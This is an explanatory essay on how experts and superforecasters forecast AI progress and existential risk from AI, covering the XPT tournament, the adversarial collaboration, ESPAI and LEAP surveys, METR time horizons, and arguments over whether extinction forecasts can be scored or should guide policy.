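Lack of time is a better explanation for the disagreement that remained in the XPT than in the collaboration. Participants in the collaboration spent 80 hours on one question, while those in the XPT spread 31 hours across dozens of forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues do wonder, though, whether longer projects and in-person meetings would work better.

Incentives were weak in both projects, at least for the questions that mattered most. The XPT paid bonuses for persuading others but not for admitting that an opponent was right, and the collaboration paid people by the hour. Participants who made their forecasts for 2100 more accurate gained nothing from it and may have lost face with their own side. No study has compared groups with stronger and weaker incentives on these questions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

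Selection accounts for much of the size of the gap in the collaboration, because the organisers chose people from the two ends of the range. It may also help explain why the gap lasted. Every sceptic had come through the XPT with a forecast below 1%, so one round of argument had already failed to persuade them. About 42% of the experts in the XPT and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI risk is common in that community. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts who volunteer for such a project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas and that this trait could drive their high estimates, but nobody has tested the participants' personalities.

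Most of the evidence suggests that the two sides disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail somewhere. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The sceptics thought that many things had to happen for humanity to die out, and the concerned group thought the same about its survival.

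When starting points are this far apart, people can agree about new evidence and still not converge. Suppose both sides agree that a new finding is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone who began at 0.1% should move to 0.3%, and someone who began at 25% should move to 50%. Both responses are correct, but the gap between their estimates has doubled. To bring the first person up to 25%, the finding would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

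*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people must have the same estimate if they started with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. People who keep disagreeing must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions, but the theorem doesn't show which side should change its estimate. The participants plainly had different starting probabilities, and many also distrusted the other side's reasoning.

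Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how open-minded people were. But those scholars could often run a study together, and some reported learning when each side's theory holds, whereas no such experiment is available for human extinction.

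### Where the two sides agreed

The disagreement was also narrower than the medians suggest. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premises concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. In the collaboration, the organisers fixed the main definition in advance, and the two sides agreed on at least one important forecast. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

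When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Most of the concerned group's probability fell before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. So part of the groups' disagreement about extinction or collapse comes from asking whether it will happen by a particular date.

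Changing the definition of existential catastrophe could also widen the disagreement. In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), Ryan Greenblatt said he thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. If AI permanently took control but left billions of people alive, this project would not have counted that as an existential catastrophe, though the ESPAI would probably count it as severe disempowerment.

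The gap remained when the organisers asked about a catastrophe that many people could survive. The median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% and 32%.

### What an average of two camps means

At the end of the collaboration, the mean forecast was 0.46% among the sceptics and 23.8% among the concerned group. The mean of all 22 forecasts was about 12%, which is 100 times the median sceptic's estimate and well below the concerned group's median. The overall median, 2.2%, described the forecasts less well than the mean did, because it fell between the highest sceptic's forecast (2%) and the lowest concerned participant's (2.4%), where there were no forecasts.

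The mean also depends on how many people the organisers invite from each side. If each side's average view had stayed the same, the mean would have been about 6% with concerned participants making up a quarter of the group, and about 18% with them making up three quarters.

The average still scores better than the average participant, by the error identity, and a reader who thinks each camp is equally likely to have the better judgement could reasonably adopt the 12%. But that reader would be relying on their own view of whom to trust, since the experts did not agree on 12%. An organiser who finds two camps should publish both estimates, with the number of people in each camp and how they were chosen. Even two estimates omit the range within each camp, and the concerned group's final forecasts ran from 2.4% to 55%.

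For some decisions, it may not matter which camp is right. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

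## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

Experts' past forecasts might show which of them to believe, although discussion did not. Nobody can yet score an estimate for 2100, but AI experts and superforecasters have also predicted test scores, mathematical proofs and the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete, and the outcomes of some of those predictions are now known.

The oldest predictions are the least informative. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates looked much like the non-experts'. This is some evidence that the experts knew nothing useful about the date, since such knowledge should have made their predictions differ from the non-experts'. It doesn't show that the two groups were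 equally accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. Dates already past were wrong, but nobody could score the others yet. The collection also left out people who named no date because they thought it was unknowable.

### Scores from the persuasion tournament

The XPT is a much better test because its participants answered the same questions at about the same time and gave probabilities. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved. These covered AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon dioxide capture.

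Domain experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

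A civil servant who shared the public's beliefs would therefore have gained a lot by adopting an expert's. But they could have done as well by using one of two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, because individual participants failed to beat either. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 84th percentile. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, and it did not beat the extended trend.

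Many of the questions suited the formulas, because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI was different. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
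| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The domain experts gave these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. The superforecasters matched the experts overall despite doing so badly on AI because these outcomes accounted for only four of the 38 questions.

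Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, in which case the experts' greater accuracy on AI was partly luck.

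Forecasters made similar errors in an earlier exercise, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the results fell in "the far right tail" of the range they had predicted. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

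### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions therefore gave no reason to trust higher estimates of existential risk more than lower ones, or the reverse.

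This result doesn't settle whether good short-range forecasters judge extinction risk better than other people. A score based on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero. For example, if only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.2. Most of the questions also had little to do with AI.

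The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but that alone doesn't show that their much lower estimate of extinction risk was wrong. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters from the XPT, also expected very capable machines by 2100, and disagreed with the concerned group about what such machines would do. Faster progress should still worry the sceptics somewhat, since it leaves less time to solve safety problems, but it doesn't affect their main argument.

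The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written a lot about AI risk, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Milestones in the ESPAI

The ESPAI offers a longer record, because Grace's team has asked about many of the same milestones since 2016. Respondents estimate when each task will be feasible, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. A task may therefore be feasible some time before anyone does it, so a forecast that looks too late may be off by more than it appears.

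The 2016 dates in this table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | AI beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by then |
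| 2016 | Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| 2016 | Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | 2026 |
| 2023 | Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | By early 2026 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize one | 2050 | 2026 |

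The entry for the payment site is a judgement based on AI agents' work on harder projects. Cotra (2026) mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents had already written a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and moved a large game to a new platform, work that would take a person weeks or months.

The mathematical entries are based on two proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding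 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Under the full wording of the question about publishable theorems, machines must prove them routinely and also choose what to prove, so a strict judge might consider those two rows unresolved.

The table can't show how often experts underestimate AI progress, because in 2026 we can score a forecast for 2045 only if the milestone has come early. Forecasts for 2045 that prove too optimistic are still open, so the forecasts with distant dates were bound to look too cautious. The first three rows avoid this problem because their dates have arrived, and they show no consistent error. The poker forecast was about right, laundry took longer than expected, and essays came about three years early, but three milestones are too few to settle the question. A better test would add up the probabilities that respondents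 gave for every milestone in a survey being reached by 2026, and compare the total with the number that machines had reached.

The errors about mathematics are too large for this selection alone to explain. In 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty within 27 years, and it took three. If the chance were the same every year until a solution came, their forecast would imply about a 7% chance of one within three years.

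### The 13-year shift

Forecasts for the most ambitious milestone, machines outperforming people at every task, can't be checked yet, but they have changed. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Grace's team also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but found no sign that this made a notable difference.

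Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Because the surveys were a year apart, the average expected wait shortened by about two years. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at everything by 2029 in the 2022 survey, and by 2027 in the 2023 survey.

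Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers watched machines learn to write fluent text and hardly changed their forecast date, then changed it by 13 years in a single year. A large revision is reasonable when people learn something surprising, but the timing of this one is odd. Perhaps many researchers had not thought hard about the question until it was widely discussed after ChatGPT came out. A government that had planned around 2060 would have had to replace that date within a year.

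### The LEAP panel and the Millennium problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts that can be checked sooner. The institute has surveyed the panel's members every month since June 2025. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any field. Its members put in more effort than ESPAI respondents, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing out their reasons.

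The different kinds of expert, including economists and industry staff, gave similar forecasts, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, while the public expected slower progress on most questions.

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

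The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Others pointed to recent gold-medal results at the Olympiad. Many of the pessimists replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas people have spent entire careers on Millennium problems without success. Some thought that current language models could never do such work and that AI would need entirely new architectures.

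The outcome is strong evidence against that last argument, since OpenAI's agents and Claude are built on language models. It is more favourable to the optimists, but one of the pieces of evidence they cited most was only roughly right, because OpenAI published the solution, not Google DeepMind. Readers in 2025 had to decide whether to trust a company's statement about its own progress, so the pessimists had good reason to be cautious.

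Some forecasts may also have been low because of the prize rules. These require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many pessimists thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, however good the mathematics was. An expert who expected AI to find a proof in 2026 could therefore still have given a low probability for 2027. Other pessimists took "substantially assist" to mean a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI, while optimists counted any real acceleration of the work. Most of the pessimists' reasons, however, were about what AI could do.

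Forecasters outside the panel were no more accurate. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the system to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, the median date of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The comparison is loose because the group is tiny and the question is stricter.

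The case also shows the limits of the formulas that did so well in the XPT. AI had solved no Millennium problems, so there was no trend to extend, and a forecast of no change would have given the event zero probability. Several pessimists reasoned similarly when they pointed out that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years.

### How long a task AI can complete

Time horizons are better suited to trend lines. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses them to measure progress. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon, defined the same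 way, is much shorter. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so neither figure measures how long they can work alone.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left, so their median will very probably prove too low.

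The experts' forecast roughly followed the long-run trend. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. Cotra describes the long-run pace for 50% horizons as a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. But progress was speeding up, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

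The panel also forecast when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after May, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026. That calculation starts from a single model, which may have been ahead of the trend, so it can't replace a measurement.

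Kinniment and colleagues also report that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, which was for 80% success. The two kinds of horizon can differ greatly. When the LEAP survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

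On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. The November result of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over, so neither prediction has a final score. But Cotra had based the revision on a very uncertain measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

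Other researchers have questioned how precisely horizons measure ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These findings affect how a horizon should be interpreted, but they don't excuse the forecasting errors, because panellists were predicting the number that METR would publish.

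### When misses are more than bad luck

One surprising outcome doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. The LEAP experts who gave a 10% chance to a Millennium solution by 2027 may have judged the evidence available in 2025 well and then seen an unlikely event happen. We need to look at many forecasts together to tell whether experts are well calibrated.

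The four AI questions in the XPT were closely related, because one wrong assumption about how fast language models would improve could have thrown off all four forecasts. If the misses shared that cause, they are not much stronger evidence than a single miss. If the questions had been unrelated, the domain experts' own forecasts would imply that all four outcomes had a joint chance of 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086, or about 0.2%, and the superforecasters' would imply about 0.003%. If the outcomes always came together, their joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

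Misses in successive years are more informative, because later forecasters could have learned from earlier misses. A group that had fully learned from its surprises would be about as likely to overestimate AI next time as to underestimate it. Yet forecasters underestimated AI on benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, on mathematics in 2023 and 2025, and very probably on time horizons in 2026. Shared error produces this pattern, and asking more people would not have removed that error. On the Millennium question, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public all gave similar forecasts.

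The evidence isn't conclusive. People write more about forecasts that failed badly than about those that were roughly right, and the laundry forecast was wrong in the other direction.

The LEAP panel shows some sign of adjusting. Its members have twice forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from the journalist Nate Silver, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among those who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But among all who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The panelists gave these answers several months before AI solved a Millennium problem.

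Moving every forecast about AI earlier would be a crude correction, because the clearest misses are in mathematics, language and software, and they give little guidance about robots or how quickly companies will adopt a new tool. Organisers would probably do better to show respondents how earlier forecasts turned out before asking for new ones. The machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's exercise became better calibrated by its second year, but the superforecasters did not, so feedback may not help everyone.

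## Whether forecasts of extinction can be checked

Forecasters will never get feedback of that kind on human extinction, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If it doesn't happen, we learn little about who was right, because nearly every forecaster thought survival was more likely.

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it about 0.4%. Suppose a reader thinks these two figures are equally likely to be right, and humanity is still here in 2101. Survival had a 99.6% chance on the lower figure and a 97% chance on the higher one, and the ratio between them is

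0.996 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

The reader should raise the chance that the lower figure is right from 50% to 50.7%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, that chance would be only 50.2% by 2050. The reader would have to see about 113 separate worlds like ours all survive to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Forecasts that give extinction a high probability within a few years can be checked. If humanity survives to 2031, someone who gave extinction a 90% chance by 2030 will look badly mistaken, because survival was about ten times as likely on the superforecasters' view. But even the concerned group's final median in the adversarial collaboration, 20% by 2100, would be hard to refute. If humanity survives to 2101, a reader who began evenly split between that figure and the sceptics' 0.12% would be only about 55.5% confident in the sceptics' figure.

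Prizes for accuracy encourage forecasters to answer 0%, whatever they believe. A forecaster can collect a prize in 2101 only if humanity survives, and in that case an answer of 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest answer of 3% gets 0.0009.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these estimates, though they don't object to academics making forecasts or companies using them. They say a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and can't do that with an estimate unless there is a good reason to believe it. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic with past cases, a trusted model or a record of accurate forecasts, but that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

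Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough for their purposes. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but only for today's technology, which is not what people are worried about.

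A model can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Researchers have tried to model AI too, for example by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

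The remaining way to check a forecast of extinction is to look at the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who is good at predicting elections would not convince anyone that aliens are about to land. They also argue that ordinary scores can't be used to identify people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

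The number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart depends heavily on how the test is set up. If both answered the same questions, the luck in the outcomes would mostly cancel, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only one in a hundred of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need only about 800. Exaggerated small risks can therefore be detected with enough questions about rare events. But forecasting tournaments rarely ask that many, and a forecaster who passed the test might still be wrong about AI.

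Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters have a reason to give high estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens. That penalty is a reason to avoid answering 0%, but not to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% gets the best expected score by answering about 1%, the probability those beliefs imply.

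They criticize surveys more than tournaments. They praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, but think policymakers should ignore a survey that reports only researchers' pooled numbers, because the researchers may all be wrong in the same way. Nobody can detect such a shared error in forecasts of extinction by waiting for the outcome.

### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor also state that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. This is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they have no past cases, model or record to support it either. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

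Their essay contains a partial answer based on a principle of fairness, that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. But many people hold a different principle, that companies have to show a product is safe before they expose the public to it. Two people could agree that the probabilities are worthless and still disagree about whether to restrict AI because they place the burden of proof on different sides.

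Grace's point about policy applies here too, since a government that refuses to pay for a precaution is also acting on a guess about the risk. Having to guess is a good reason to state the guess openly, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) respond to the complaint that nobody can forecast decades ahead. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their short-range forecasts quickly and so help governments make small, timely adjustments. That is reasonable if a catastrophe comes with warning signs, but such forecasters would be little help against one that arrives suddenly.

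Karger and colleagues conceded part of the criticism in the journal version of the XPT study, published the year after the essay. They acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events, but they still think their methods can inform important debates.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a position in between, which is to keep consulting experts but stop asking them only for a probability. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three alone, you might give a star a 1/3 chance. Lohn instead uses two figures. Belief, the evidence for a star, is 1/6 because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. Plausibility is 4/6 because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The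 gap between the two figures represents your ignorance.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence an expert has. One expert who says 25% may have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest to safety. Another may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% pointing to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and the remaining 99.6% unknown. Both say 25% because the ratio is one to three in each case. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

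An official could at least see from the answers how much of an estimate comes from evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor complain is missing. But experts would have to judge the strength of the evidence as subjectively as they now judge the probability, and nobody could score those judgements either. An official who learns that the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and its Plausibility 99.7% would still have to decide what to do.

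### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Researchers can score forecasts before 2100 by comparing forecasters with one another. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best guess at the others' answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

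Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give a simple model of this. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth θ, with weight α, and is paid for being close to the others' average forecast f̄, with weight π. The best forecast is then

f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster's information is equally likely to err in either direction. A forecaster's best guess at the truth is therefore also their best guess at the others' average forecast, and the formula simplifies to their honest forecast.

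This assumption rules out shared error, which is the main worry about experts on AI. If they have all read the same misleading paper and overestimate a risk by 4 percentage points, they will still predict one another perfectly and win prizes, because the score depends only on how well they agree.

Forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Honest effort is the only stable choice if they all know that at least one of them will always do the work and they expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer. People who have worked hard on forecasting extinction from AI reach very different answers.

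The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. If a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few people read, using it could move their forecast away from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

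In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some people could win prizes for accuracy, others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the lottery group's average. The lottery group's median was 0.34 standard deviations better than its average, which a few very bad forecasters pulled down. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better.

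So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do, at least on questions about the next few weeks where everyone has a link to past data. A forecaster who looks up recent oil prices can expect the panel to have done the same, but there is no comparable data for human extinction.

A second study, in August 2020, used reciprocal scoring on questions that had no checkable answer. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but deaths that year had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Skilled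 forecasters can therefore agree closely on how policies compare and still greatly underestimate the size of the problem.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, by about 15% on average. An error of that size is small for a count of deaths, but the error could be much larger for forecasts of extinction. For example, someone who believes the risk is 25% and expects the other group's median to be 1% can earn the bonus only by answering 1%.

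For its long-range questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They lost points for this, but that does not show that their own forecasts about AI were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a problem with repeating the tournament. Future participants can start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly, so their forecasts might agree more closely just because everyone had read the same report.

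Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. Organisers can check whether extinction forecasts become less noisy, but not whether they become more accurate.

### Asking how a panel will vote

Researchers can also score forecasts by asking people to predict what a group of experts will later conclude. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid version, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cancer treatments. Reasonable people might still disagree in 2030 about which version came closest, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose each one. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid".

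The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, while the most likely single result is 10%. The same beliefs could produce an answer of 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on how the panellist reads the question. At least one respondent later said he had given his probability of the scenario by mistake.

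The institute corrected the report within a few weeks. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Readers had also noticed that respondents had to choose the closest of three descriptions, so "slow" includes any world with even less progress than the slow scenario describes. The institute agreed to clarify this. Its researchers defended the question because they can score the answers in 2030, and pointed out that it was only one of 18. Both points are fair, but the correction can't show what each respondent meant. Asking for the probability and the expected vote separately would have avoided the problem.

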